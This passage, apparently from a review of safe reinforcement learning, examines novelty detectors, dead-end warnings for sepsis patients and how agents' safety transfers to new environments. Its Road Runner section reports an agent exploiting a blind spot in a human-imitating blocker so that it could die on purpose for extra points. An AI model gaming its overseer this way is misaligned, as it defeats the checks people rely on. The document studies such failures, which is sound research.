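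This claim conflicts with Maguire and colleagues' objection to prepared rules, but the two concern different situations. Richter and Roy's robot generally has time to slow down when it enters a new type of surroundings. Maguire and colleagues were thinking of events that unfold fast, and their own system uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error both to raise the alarm and to choose actions. Richter and Roy's claim would hold in emergencies too only if the danger looked unfamiliar and the cautious behaviour were safe wherever the alarm went off.

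### Dangers that look familiar

Richter and Roy also demonstrated their autoencoder on a simpler problem, training it on handwritten digits and then testing whether it recognised letters as novel. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021) repeated this test in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, using 30,000 training images. The autoencoder accepted all 100 test digits as familiar and flagged all 100 letters as novel. When the researchers trained it without any 2s, 3s or 5s, it accepted 83% of the test images of those digits as familiar.

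The digit 3 has much the same curves as an 8 or a 9, so an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild those can also rebuild a 3. It could likewise rebuild a new danger made of familiar parts. Rausch and colleagues give the example of two similar pictures of pedestrians near a zebra crossing, where the car has to stop in one but can drive on in the other.

They also used an ordinary digit classifier as a novelty detector, treating an image as novel unless the classifier was at least 99% sure of its category. It made the opposite mistakes, flagging 86 of 100 unseen digits as novel and accepting 69 of 100 letters as digits.

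Rausch and colleagues improved on both. A different arrangement of layers in the autoencoder reduced the share of unseen digits it missed from 83% to 8%. They then ran the classifier on each image before and after reconstruction and flagged the image if the two answers differed. This caught every unseen digit and every letter, but the share of familiar digits flagged rose from 8% to 20%. The researchers also chose the arrangement of layers by testing it on this same task, so the method may do worse on others. They argue that a false alarm is less serious than a miss, which is true of any single image, but a robot that slows down for one familiar view in five loses much of the speed it gained from the network.

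The robot can also miss small hazards, because the reconstruction error is an average over the whole image. Suppose that familiar images have an error of 0.005, the threshold is 0.01, and a cable stretched across the corridor covers 1% of the picture. If the autoencoder gets the brightness of every pixel in the cable wrong by 0.5, this adds only 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 to the error. The total is about 0.0075, which is below the threshold, so the robot drives into the cable at full speed.

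The autoencoder's errors are harder to interpret when scenes vary a lot. According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy warned that comparing images pixel by pixel would not work well in places such as real roads. Chen and colleagues tested this by training an autoencoder on more than 45,000 pictures taken while driving in Mountain View, California. It reproduced even familiar roads as a blur, and its errors did not clearly distinguish pictures of those roads from pictures of an indoor track for model cars.

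The measure can also react to changes that don't matter. In one of their examples, adding random noise to a picture and brightening it produced almost the same pixel error, 91.7 and 90.6, although the brightened picture looked nearly identical to the original. A robot that uses this measure might therefore slow down whenever the light gets brighter.

Chen and colleagues kept only the parts of each image that influenced the network that steers the car, and they replaced the pixel error with a measure of how similar two images are in structure. The new detector flagged all 500 pictures of the indoor track. This was an easy test, since a model racetrack looks nothing like a Californian road. Filtering the images could make some dangers harder to detect. If the steering network has never learned to respond to hatches, the filter may remove the hatch before the image reaches the autoencoder.

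### Asking the network how sure it is

Another option is to measure the uncertainty of the collision predictor itself. An ensemble does this by training several networks separately on the same task and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Dropout compares repeated predictions from a single network, with different random parts switched off each time. Richter and Roy doubted that such methods would efficiently give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data.

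Their doubt is reasonable, because five networks trained on the same corridors might all learn that an empty floor means no collision. If all five then assign a low risk to the open hatch, their agreement makes the system more confident in a wrong answer.

Other researchers nevertheless got useful results from these methods. The robot in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) moved cautiously when its collision predictor was uncertain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), by Lütjens, Everett and How, combined dropout with bootstrapping, in which each network in an ensemble learns from a different random sample of the data. When pedestrians behaved in ways absent from the training data, a robot using both methods avoided them more cautiously than one without uncertainty estimates.

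This shows that uncertainty estimates can help with some kinds of novelty, but it does not refute Richter and Roy, whose doubt was about inputs very different from anything in training. The experiment used pedestrians who walked strangely, which is closer to changed conditions than to a new kind of danger.

Even with moderate novelty, whether a predictor's uncertainty rises depends on the method. *Fully Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared two collision predictors in novel scenarios, where both became less accurate. One, which keeps a probability distribution over each of its weights, also became more uncertain, and its agent behaved more cautiously. The other's uncertainty did not rise, so its agent had no signal that the predictions had become less reliable.

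An agent's ordinary outputs seem to be an even worse guide to danger. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) studied agents that follow verbal directions through simulated buildings, and tested whether anything in their outputs predicted an imminent collision. It used a standard measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a signal is higher at a random moment before a collision than at a random safe moment. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The agents' outputs scored between 0.30 and 0.67, and several were below 0.5, which means they tended to be higher at safe moments. Because the direction varied from agent to agent, reversing the signal for all of them would not work.

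Measurements of the distance to nearby surfaces did better, scoring 0.76 to 0.83 on one of the study's two sets of routes. The agent's recent movements scored 0.86 to 0.98, but mainly because an agent that has just bumped into something tends to bump into it again. Only the distance measurements helped much in predicting the first contact. They don't depend on whether the agent has seen a similar place before, so they can also warn of an ordinary wall in a familiar corridor, where nothing should trigger a novelty detector.

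### Novelty detectors in 2026

A reinforcement learning agent can also check whether the world responds to its actions as usual. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared fifteen novelty detectors in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, a walking humanoid and a simple video game. The detectors had trained only on normal runs. The anomalies included corrupted observations, incorrectly executed actions and changes in the physics. Each anomaly began a third of the way through a run.

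The researchers' own detector had the highest AUROC, 0.958. It contains one network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another that predicts the current state from the next one. At each step, the detector compares how well the two predictions fit what happened. It then measures how far this comparison is from its normal value at that point in a run, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. A version without the backward network did about as well overall and raised the alarm sooner, so the researchers recommend that simpler version.

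An AUROC of 0.958 still allows many false alarms. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps, the detector also flags 12.8% of normal ones. Suppose a robot takes 100,000 steps, of which 100 are anomalous. The detector flags 95 of the anomalous steps and about 12,800 of the normal ones, so only about one flagged step in 136 is an anomaly. If the robot slows down whenever a step is flagged, it will drive slowly about an eighth of the time without needing to.

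Designers also need examples of anomalies to set a threshold that catches 95% of them. With normal data alone, they can choose the false-alarm rate, which Richter and Roy set at 1%, but they can't tell what share of new dangers the detector will catch.

Averaging the score over 20 steps raises the detector's AUROC by 0.04 for anomalies of medium severity, but it delays detection. Suppose the score is normally 1, the threshold is 3 and an anomaly raises the score to 5. The average then takes ten steps to reach the threshold. A delivery robot that makes ten decisions a second and travels at 1.5 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres during that one-second delay.

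On a freshly mopped floor, even a detector with no averaging delay would be too late. The floor may look dry, so the robot starts braking 40 centimetres from the wall as usual. After a tenth of a second, it is moving at 1.3 metres per second instead of the expected 0.9, and a detector that monitors its motion could now detect the problem. By then the robot is 26 centimetres from the wall and needs another 43 to stop.

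Mittag and colleagues also found that eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect anomalies in runs that contained none. A detector's score can drift upwards during a normal run, for instance because the later steps are harder to predict. Comparing the scores before and after an anomaly then makes the drift look like detection. The researchers avoided this by comparing each step with the same step in a matching run without an anomaly. In an earlier study by Mittag, this correction reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, little better than guessing. Results from older studies without such a check may therefore be too optimistic.

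Faults in the sensors, motors and physics mostly belong to the "changed conditions" grade of novelty, so these results give little indication of how well the detectors would work on a new kind of danger, such as the descending fire shutter.

### When slowing down is not enough

Even a correct and timely alarm only helps if the cautious behaviour is safe. In Richter and colleagues' 2015 system, the guarantee that the car can always stop in free space rests on the assumptions that the map stays fixed, the car moves exactly as predicted and the scanner makes no errors. A closing shutter breaks the first assumption. A wet, mopped floor breaks the second, because the car would need far more room to stop than the rule allowed. The cautious behaviour can therefore fail in the same changed conditions as the learned one.

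Choosing another of the agent's own options may not work either. *Successful but Unsafe* found that, depending on the agent, only 0.4% to 4% of risky decisions had a safe alternative that the agent rated almost as highly as the risky action. A safe response will therefore usually have to come from outside the task policy, as it does in Richter and Roy's system.

Another problem is that a robot driving fast when it switches to the cautious rule may be unable to stop in time, whereas one that always follows the rule remains able to. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the car needs about 8 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second and about 3 metres to stop from 6 metres per second. In Richter and colleagues' illustration of the fast turn, every available emergency stop would take the car into space it has not yet seen.

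Suppose such a car comes round the corner and finds a stack of crates unlike anything in its training images. The detector immediately flags the view as unfamiliar and the car brakes, but if the crates are 2 metres away it will still hit them. The 2015 car had no such accident in the experiments, so the risk may be small in ordinary buildings. The risk is largest when a new danger appears in familiar surroundings, because the car drives fastest there.

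## Hospital records of deaths: finding treatments to avoid

The car that comes round a corner 2 metres from a stack of crates is in a dead end, because it will hit them whatever it does. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues looked for dead ends in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make the organs fail. They wanted to warn doctors before a patient reached a dead end and to identify the treatments that lead to one.

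All the learning here is offline, because it would be unethical to give patients a doubtful treatment to test a network's prediction about it. Recovery RL, by contrast, could correct its safety critic as the robot practised.

For the same reason, the researchers looked for treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment. Finding the best one would require knowing how all the alternatives would have turned out, and the records contain only what doctors did. Knowing that similar patients died after receiving a treatment may be enough to advise against it. Taylor Killian, one of the researchers, told MIT News that learning what to avoid therefore needs less data.

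### One network for deaths and one for recoveries

The method trains two networks on the same records. Both learn by a recursion like the safety critic's, but with a discount factor of 1, so a death three days later counts as much as one four hours later.

For the first network, the reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. Its value for a treatment, Q_D, is the negative of the probability that the patient will die after receiving that treatment now and the best possible treatments from then on. For the second network, the reward is +1 when a patient recovers, and its value, Q_R, is the probability of recovery under the same assumption. In a dead end, the patient will die even with the best care, so Q_D is −1 for every treatment.

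Fatemi and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained first network would divide the chance of death into three parts:

$$-Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D$$

P_D is the chance that treatment a takes a patient in state s into a dead end, and F_D is the chance that the patient dies before the next decision. M_D is the chance that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best care.

Suppose a treatment puts 60% of patients into a dead end and kills 5% at once. Another 25% become seriously ill, and one in five of these will die despite the best care. The remaining 10% recover. The total chance of death is 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.70, so Q_D is −0.7.

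The researchers then cap how often a policy π may choose each treatment:

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

A policy may therefore choose this treatment at most 30% of the time. The cap guarantees that if a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability at least λ, the policy chooses it with probability at most 1 − λ. In the example, λ is 0.65, so the guarantee alone would allow the treatment up to 35% of the time. The 30% cap is slightly stricter because it also includes patients who die later.

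On its own, the cap gives weak protection. If one treatment carries a 1% risk of death, no doctor would choose one with a 70% risk, but the rule still permits the riskier treatment in three cases out of ten. A policy that used the full allowance would have an average risk of about 22%. In a true dead end, the rule forbids every option, including giving no treatment. However, no policy in the study chose treatments. The researchers used the values only to raise flags that a doctor could act on.

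Every record ends in either death or recovery, so in theory Q_R should equal 1 + Q_D and the second network is redundant. The researchers trained it as a check on the first and raised a flag only when both networks crossed their thresholds.

### The patients and the thresholds

The data came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and covered 19,611 adults treated between 2001 and 2012, of whom 1,881 died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps, each with 44 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and one of 25 treatments. Each treatment combined one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

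A single set of measurements doesn't show whether a patient is getting better or worse. A blood pressure of 90 is more worrying if it was 130 four hours earlier than if it was 70. The researchers therefore trained a third network to process the measurements and treatments in order, compress them into 64 numbers, and predict the next measurements from those numbers. The other two networks received the 64 numbers as the patient's state.

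The researchers chose thresholds to separate patients who died from patients who survived. They gave a treatment a red flag when its Q_D was below −0.25 and its Q_R below 0.75, which corresponds to a 25% chance of death. A yellow flag corresponded to 15%. They flagged a patient's state when the median value of all 25 treatments crossed the thresholds. Using the median prevents one badly wrong estimate from determining whether a state is flagged, but up to 12 treatments in a flagged state can still be on the safe side of a threshold.

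A red flag is thus a much weaker condition than a dead end, where death is certain whatever the treatment. In a small test maze where the researchers had placed the dead ends themselves, thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated most of the dead ends from other positions. The researchers warn that red flags are not exact dead ends, yet they conclude that dead ends exist in real clinical data. A 25% threshold is too weak to support that conclusion.

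### How early the flags appeared

The researchers kept 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived for testing. The table gives the share with a red flag at various times before the end of the record, counting only patients whose records were long enough:

| Hours before the end | State flagged, died | State flagged, survived | Treatment flagged, died | Treatment flagged, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
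| 72 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

Four hours before the end, about 62 patients who died and about 8 who survived had a red flag on their state, so about nine in ten red flags were correct. But 78% of the patients who died had no red flag. Roughly 18% of those who died had a yellow flag instead, so more than half had no warning at that point.

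Fatemi and colleagues also report that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. But in the table, the networks flagged 12.2% of treatments and 10.6% of states at 24 hours, so most flagged treatments probably went to patients for whom the typical alternative was also over the threshold. The flags may therefore reflect how ill the patients were rather than what the treatments did.

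### Reasons that nobody wrote down

The researchers looked more closely at 151 patients, about half of whom died, around the time of their first flag. Four to eight hours before the flag, the patients' condition worsened and doctors gave much more fluid and vasopressor. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the treatment may have contributed to the decline. This is possible, since treating sepsis can do harm. But doctors also raise doses because a patient is getting worse, and the records would look much the same in either case.

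The difficulty is confounding, in which something influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose that 200 patients have identical measurements. A doctor notices that half of them have cold, mottled skin, but nobody records this. She gives these 100 patients a high dose of vasopressor and 40 die, where 50 would have died without it. The other 100 get a low dose and 10 die. A network trained on these records would estimate a 40% risk of death for the high dose and 10% for the low dose. It would cap the high dose at 60% and the low dose at 90%, although the high dose saved ten lives. More records of this kind would make the estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

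Recovery RL had less of this problem because the researchers staged the accidents themselves, partly at random, whereas doctors do not choose treatments at random. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, notes that reinforcement learning on hospital records assumes there is no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true". It gives a clinician's overall impression of a patient as an example of an unmeasured confounder, and advises treating most results as hypotheses to test.

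Fatemi and colleagues argue that the patients who died were not inherently different, because their values and their scores on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure, were similar before the first flag. This similarity rules out only differences that the measurements capture.

The label "death" is also a problem because the researchers applied it to the last recorded point before a patient died, which could be when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. In all three cases they describe in detail, the notes record discussions or decisions about ending life support. If doctors usually stop treating patients with a certain pattern of results, nearly all of those patients die, and the pattern looks like a dead end even if further treatment would have saved some of them.

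### Treatments that doctors rarely gave

The networks produce a value for all 25 treatments in every state, including treatments that hardly any similar patient received. The values for these rare treatments are extrapolations, and the recursion can spread their errors. Suppose the estimated risk in one state is correctly 50% for 24 treatments, but wrongly 10% for one that doctors almost never use there. The recursion assumes the best possible treatment at each later step, so it uses the 10%, and every earlier state that leads there looks safer than it is. Fatemi and colleagues say that such overestimates of safety cause more missed dangers and fewer false alarms, which fits their results.

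*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) addressed this with a training penalty that discourages high values for treatments absent from the data. It also replaced each treatment's average outcome with the average of its worst outcomes. The networks produce 1,000 sample outcomes per treatment, so if the designers choose the worst tenth, the system averages the lowest 100.

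They tested the new version on 6,188 patients, of whom 836 died, using one-hour steps. It raised its first warning about 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. Its AUROC for telling patients who died from those who survived was 0.79, against 0.66 for the original. The penalty and the change to worst outcomes each raised it to 0.77 on its own. The 20% increase in detection that the researchers report is the relative increase in AUROC, not the share of additional patients detected.

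It is not obvious why looking at the worst outcomes should help, because each record ends in either death or survival. If a treatment carries a 5% chance of death, half of the patients in the worst tenth of outcomes die, so the worst-case risk is 0.5. With accurate estimates, a threshold of 0.5 on the worst-case risk would therefore flag the same treatments as a threshold of 5% on the ordinary risk. The better AUROC must come from how the new networks learn. The earlier warnings may come partly from a more sensitive alarm, since Killian and colleagues found that the new version also flagged survivors earlier, by a similar margin.

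*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) used generative models to create synthetic examples of rare but critical treatments, which the records covered poorly. This can balance a dataset, but a generator trained on hospital records has no information about how patients would have responded to treatments that nobody gave them.

### Patients outside the records

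Both studies tested on patients from the same hospital as the training patients, so the tests covered only new cases of a danger already seen in training. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the researchers hoped to test the first version on data from other hospitals, but the 2023 study used the same Boston hospital, over a period that overlaps with the first dataset's. Both studies also excluded stays shorter than 12 hours, which removed the patients who died fastest.

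Conditions can change even between hospital departments. The review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes an attempt in emergency care to apply the method of the AI Clinician, an earlier system that recommends treatments for sepsis. By the sixth hour, fewer than 1% of the patients had complete data, and 49% received no treatment.

The timing of decisions can also change. Doctors don't act at fixed intervals, but both studies divided their records into equal steps, four hours long in the first and one hour long in the second. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found in a simulated trial that treatment policies trained on such fixed steps adapt poorly to irregular ones. The usual tests on past records do not reveal this weakness if those records have the same fixed steps. The trial concerned policies that choose treatments, so flags may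 be less affected, but both studies tested their dead-end systems only on records with fixed steps.

A new disease would pose a danger that is missing from the training data. For example, the later dataset ends in 2019, so it contains no patients with COVID-19, which can also cause sepsis. The networks would still produce a value for such a patient from the usual measurements, and neither version has a novelty detector to warn the doctor that the value may be meaningless.

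## Agents moved to worlds they were not trained in

The sepsis studies did not establish how well their flags would work in another hospital. Transfer to new settings is easier to test in a simulator, where researchers can train an agent in some environments, move it to others and count its accidents.

### Lava in an unfamiliar grid

In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested agents in 5-by-5 grids they had not been trained in. Each grid contained walls, a green goal cell and a red lava cell. The agent gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for stepping on the lava, and either event ended the episode. The grids differed only in layout, so an agent that had learned never to step on red would have been safe in every one.

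The researchers counted the share of test grids in which the agent stepped on the lava, which they called a catastrophe, and the share in which it reached the goal. The two shares do not add up to 100% because an agent could also run out of time after 50 steps, which the researchers considered an acceptable failure. Each agent had one attempt at each test grid and could not learn from it.

The agents trained on between 1 and 1,000 grids. Each was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from every available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Agents trained on 1,000 grids performed almost perfectly on those grids but still walked into lava in some test grids. When they failed to reach the goal, they often ended up in the lava instead of running out of time. Kenton and colleagues plotted the catastrophe rates but did not print the numbers, so there is no precise figure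 for the gap between training and test.

Missing information doesn't explain these accidents. In one version of the task the agent saw the whole grid, and in the other it saw only the 3 by 3 cells around it and uncovered the rest as it moved. Agents that saw the whole grid solved more of the test grids but had a similar catastrophe rate. Even the smaller view included every neighbouring cell, so the agent could see the lava before stepping on it.

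More variety in training might close the gap. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained on 10,000 grids generalised perfectly to similar ones, although that work did not measure safety. Tiny grids are easy to generate in such numbers, but realistic simulations of buildings or roads would be much harder to produce.

### Averaging and blocking

The researchers then tried to make the agents safer without adding grids. One method used an ensemble of nine DQNs, each with different starting values, and chose actions by averaging their estimates. Suppose that moving left leads into the lava. Eight networks correctly give that move a low value of −0.8, but the ninth was never trained on this layout and gives it 0.9. The ninth network alone would move left, but the average is about −0.6, so the ensemble chooses another action. In one test grid the researchers illustrate, exactly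 one of the nine networks would have stepped into the lava, and averaging prevented it.

The other method was a blocker, a classifier that predicts whether an action will cause a catastrophe. It learned from the DQN's own accidents in training, so nobody had to label them. If the blocker's estimated chance of a catastrophe was above 50%, the agent tried its next-best action. If the blocker rejected every action, the episode ended.

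Both methods significantly reduced catastrophes in the test grids, even with few training grids, but neither eliminated them. With more than 100 training grids, the agent with a blocker solved fewer test grids than the plain DQN, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves. OATML, the Oxford research group in which the study began, claims in a blog post that the modifications did not reduce the share of grids solved, but the paper's account is more specific and probably more reliable.

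A blocker of this kind checks only the next action. Kenton and colleagues point out that it can't help with an action that makes a catastrophe many steps later unavoidable. This never happened in the grids, because an agent next to the lava could always step away.

### A danger five steps ahead

CoinRun is a platform game with automatically generated levels, where the agent has to run and jump past hazards to reach a coin. According to OATML, the agent can land in lava about five steps after a bad jump, and it can't change course in mid-air. The researchers trained ensembles of five agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new ones.

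Averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes in this game. OATML suspects that averaging can make the agent act inconsistently from one step to the next. For example, some ensemble members might clear a pit by jumping early and others by taking a longer run-up. If averaging produces the early jump at one step and the run-up at the next, the agent may do neither properly. Switching plans does less harm in a grid, where each move takes a single step.

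The researchers also tested whether the ensemble could at least warn a human supervisor. Their warning signal combined the average of the five agents' value estimates with the standard deviation, which measures how much the estimates disagree. They used data from 1,000 new levels to check how well the signal predicted a catastrophe within the next one or ten steps.

Disagreement improved predictions one step ahead when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less with 200 training levels, and less again for predictions ten steps ahead. This limits its value as an alarm for lava pits, because one step before the agent lands in the lava, it is already in the air and the supervisor can do nothing. A warning ten steps ahead would come in time, but disagreement improves those predictions less.

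### An agent that found the gaps in its blocker

Saunders and colleagues trained a blocker to imitate a human overseer and used it to supervise an agent that could gain from the blocker's mistakes. In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by going on to the second. The first version of the blocker prevented this for a long time, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. That position looked unlike the others, and the blocker presumably misclassified it. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The agent had found a new instance of the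 same danger, the Coyote, rather than a new kind of danger. But it had kept searching until it found an instance that the blocker got wrong, and a test on randomly chosen levels can miss such cases.

The same kind of blocker worked much better in Pong, which had a single forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe by several agents that were not used to train it, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the zone. The researchers chose only catastrophes that an agent could still avoid at the last moment, which excludes cases such as a bad jump in CoinRun.

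Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time this method takes. They multiplied the time per frame by the number of frames per catastrophe and the number of example catastrophes the blocker needs. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoids most catastrophes produces examples much more slowly. At one catastrophe per 100,000 frames, collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days.

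### CARL: practise recklessly, then drive carefully

In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), Zhang, Cheung and colleagues present CARL, a system that keeps learning after the move to a new environment. They compare it to a driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who starts slowly and takes wide turns until she knows how the car responds. CARL first practises in varied simulated environments where catastrophes don't matter. It then moves to a safety-critical environment, where it acts cautiously and updates its predictions as it gathers experience.

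During practice, CARL trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state and whether that state is catastrophic. The environments vary in ways that the agent can't observe directly, such as the width of the car it is driving. The models therefore have to learn a range of possible outcomes for each action. In the new environment, CARL plans ahead much as Recovery RL's model-based recovery policy does, but it looks for the sequence of actions A with the highest score:

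$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\,g(A)$$

R(A) is the average reward that the models predict, and λ sets how much weight the agent gives to safety. CARL computes g(A) by adding up the fraction of models that predict a catastrophe at each step of the sequence.

Suppose five models evaluate a three-step plan to cut a corner. None predicts a collision at the first step, one does at the second and two do at the third, so g is 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If the predicted reward is 80 and λ is 100, the plan scores 20. A wide turn with a predicted reward of 50 and no predicted collisions scores 50, so the car takes the wide turn.

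A second version of CARL needs no labels for catastrophes. It scores each plan by the average of the worst half of its predicted rewards. If half of a plan's predicted rewards are 30 and the other half are −5, their average is 12.5, but this version scores the plan at −5.

The researchers tested CARL on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Practice environments | New environments | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
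| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 and 1.0 to 2.5 | Pole falls below the cart, or cart leaves its rail |
| Turning a corner in a car | Car width 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.125 to 0.2 | Car touches the edge of the road |
| Running with a disabled joint | Various joints disabled | Front foot disabled | Head touches the ground |
| Rotating two balls in a robotic hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255 and 0.0275 to 0.029 | Hand drops a ball |

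CARL is most informatively compared with an agent that practised in the same environments and updated its models in the same way but ignored risk when planning, since any difference between the two should come mainly from CARL's caution. When the car was at its widest, twice the maximum width in practice, only CARL completed the turn. It drove more slowly and swung wide, sometimes so wide that it had to back up to finish. The other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every attempt. CARL also dropped the balls less often than the agent without caution at every size tested. With the front foot disabled, CARL had the fewest catastrophes and earned about 1,400 points, compared with nearly 1,200 for the agent without caution.

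These results are for the version that predicts catastrophes. The version that predicts low rewards did worse than the agent without caution in the ball task and earned only 750 points in the running task. Predicting low rewards apparently worked much less well than learning which states were dangerous.

With poles of length 1.5 and above, nearly every method, including CARL, had a catastrophe in all ten attempts. CARL's caution only kept the pole up for longer. In conditions close to those in training, that caution slightly reduced CARL's reward on the cart and car tasks.

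### MESA: a safety critic that adapts quickly

MESA, a system by Luo and colleagues, applies Recovery RL's safety critic and recovery policy to the same problem. It uses meta-learning only for the safety critic, training it on several environments so that it can adapt to another with a few further training steps. The recovery policy trains as it does in Recovery RL. In five simulated tasks, MESA had up to two times fewer violations than earlier methods while learning in the new environment. The advantage was clearest for running robots that had lost power in a joint. In simple navigation, a critic trained on all the old data together did nearly as well, probably because the change in physics barely affected which actions were safe.

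MESA needs a small set of offline data from the new environment that includes violations. For one navigation task, about 100 transitions with 15 violations were enough. For a four-legged robot with a disabled joint, the set contained 40,000 transitions and 11,200 violations. MESA's violation count excludes the violations in this data. The comparison with other methods that receive the same data is still fair, but a robot that has to fall thousands of times before its safety mechanism is ready is not safe in the new environment in any ordinary sense.

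Luo and colleagues also trained MESA on a running robot whose joints had lost all power and tested it on one whose joints kept 50% to 95% of their power. MESA had fewer violations than the critic trained on all the old data together. They treat this as a larger change, but a joint with 95% of its power is nearly normal, so the test may have been easier than it looks.

### Diabetes, drones and bags of sweets

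Current methods can still fail when conditions change. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met their safety limits on the training patients often violated them on new ones. The agents couldn't observe how strongly each patient responded to insulin. A dose that lowers one patient's blood glucose from 180 to 120 milligrams per decilitre would lower it to 60, which is dangerously low, in a patient twice as sensitive.

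The researchers added a shield that predicts each patient's glucose and discourages doses likely to take it too high or too low. It adapts to a new patient by combining several learned patterns of glucose change, weighted to best fit that patient's recent history. With two of the stronger algorithms, it increased the time that patients spent in the healthy range by 13% to 14%. As a fallback, the shield blocks insulin and recommends fast-acting carbohydrates when glucose is below 60. Small prediction errors between 60 and 80 led to repeated, unnecessary corrections, so in that range the shield leaves the decision to the original policy, whose safety did not transfer.

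Slutzky and Slor (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safety is harder to transfer than skill because the relationship between a task and its safe execution is more complex than that between a task and its execution alone. For example, if a delivery robot's destination moves slightly to the right, the straight route to it also moves slightly, but the safe route may switch from one side of a pillar to the other. They trained a neural network to imitate safe and unsafe teachers flying a simulated quadcopter, and did the same with a language-model agent doing customer-management work. Both kinds of teacher were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teachers were considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

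Other results are more encouraging. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that what an agent learns about safety in one task gives it a useful start in another, though the agent also trains on the new task, whereas Slutzky and Slor's agents had no further training. In *SafeLoop* (2026), a system for robot arms, one network reduces each scene to four categories of risk, and a small module uses those categories to make decisions. The module could be reused on unseen tasks, where it did better than a policy that learned directly from the full history of observations.

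An agent may recognise a danger under changed conditions and still fail to prevent it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trained a safety filter to stop a robot arm from spilling a bag of red Skittles, then replayed an unsafe movement with other bags. With a bag of classic M&M's, the filter activated before the spill but failed to prevent it. The researchers suggest that their image network recognises different bags as the same sort of object, which would be enough only if the bags also behaved the same way.

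The difficulty of a transfer test depends on how the researchers choose the new environments. Kenton and colleagues drew their training and test grids from the same random process. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), obstacles are mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in testing, so an agent that has only learned to avoid the centre will fail. This test is harder, but the agent still faces a type of danger it encountered in training.

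The same is true of the other tests described so far:

| Study | What changed after training | Grade of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Layout of grids and game levels | New instance |
| Saunders and colleagues | How the agent met a familiar danger | New instance |
| *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* | Typical position of obstacles | New instance |
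| Slutzky and Slor | The task | Closest to a new instance |
| Zhang, Cheung and colleagues | Pole length, car width, disabled joint, ball size | Changed conditions |
| Luo and colleagues | Physics of movement, pole length, power in the joints | Changed conditions |
| Kwon and colleagues | Patients' response to insulin and food | Changed conditions |
| *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* | Colour and contents of the bag, background | Changed conditions |

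None of them tests a new kind of danger. Luo and colleagues rule it out in their problem definition, where the physics may change but the states that count as violations stay the same.

### A danger that the model imagined away

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a closer example, a simulated car that has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The car's safety filter relies on a world model, a network that learns from recorded images and actions to predict what will happen next. The recordings never showed the car entering the purple rectangle, and the model predicted that a car driving into it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive in.

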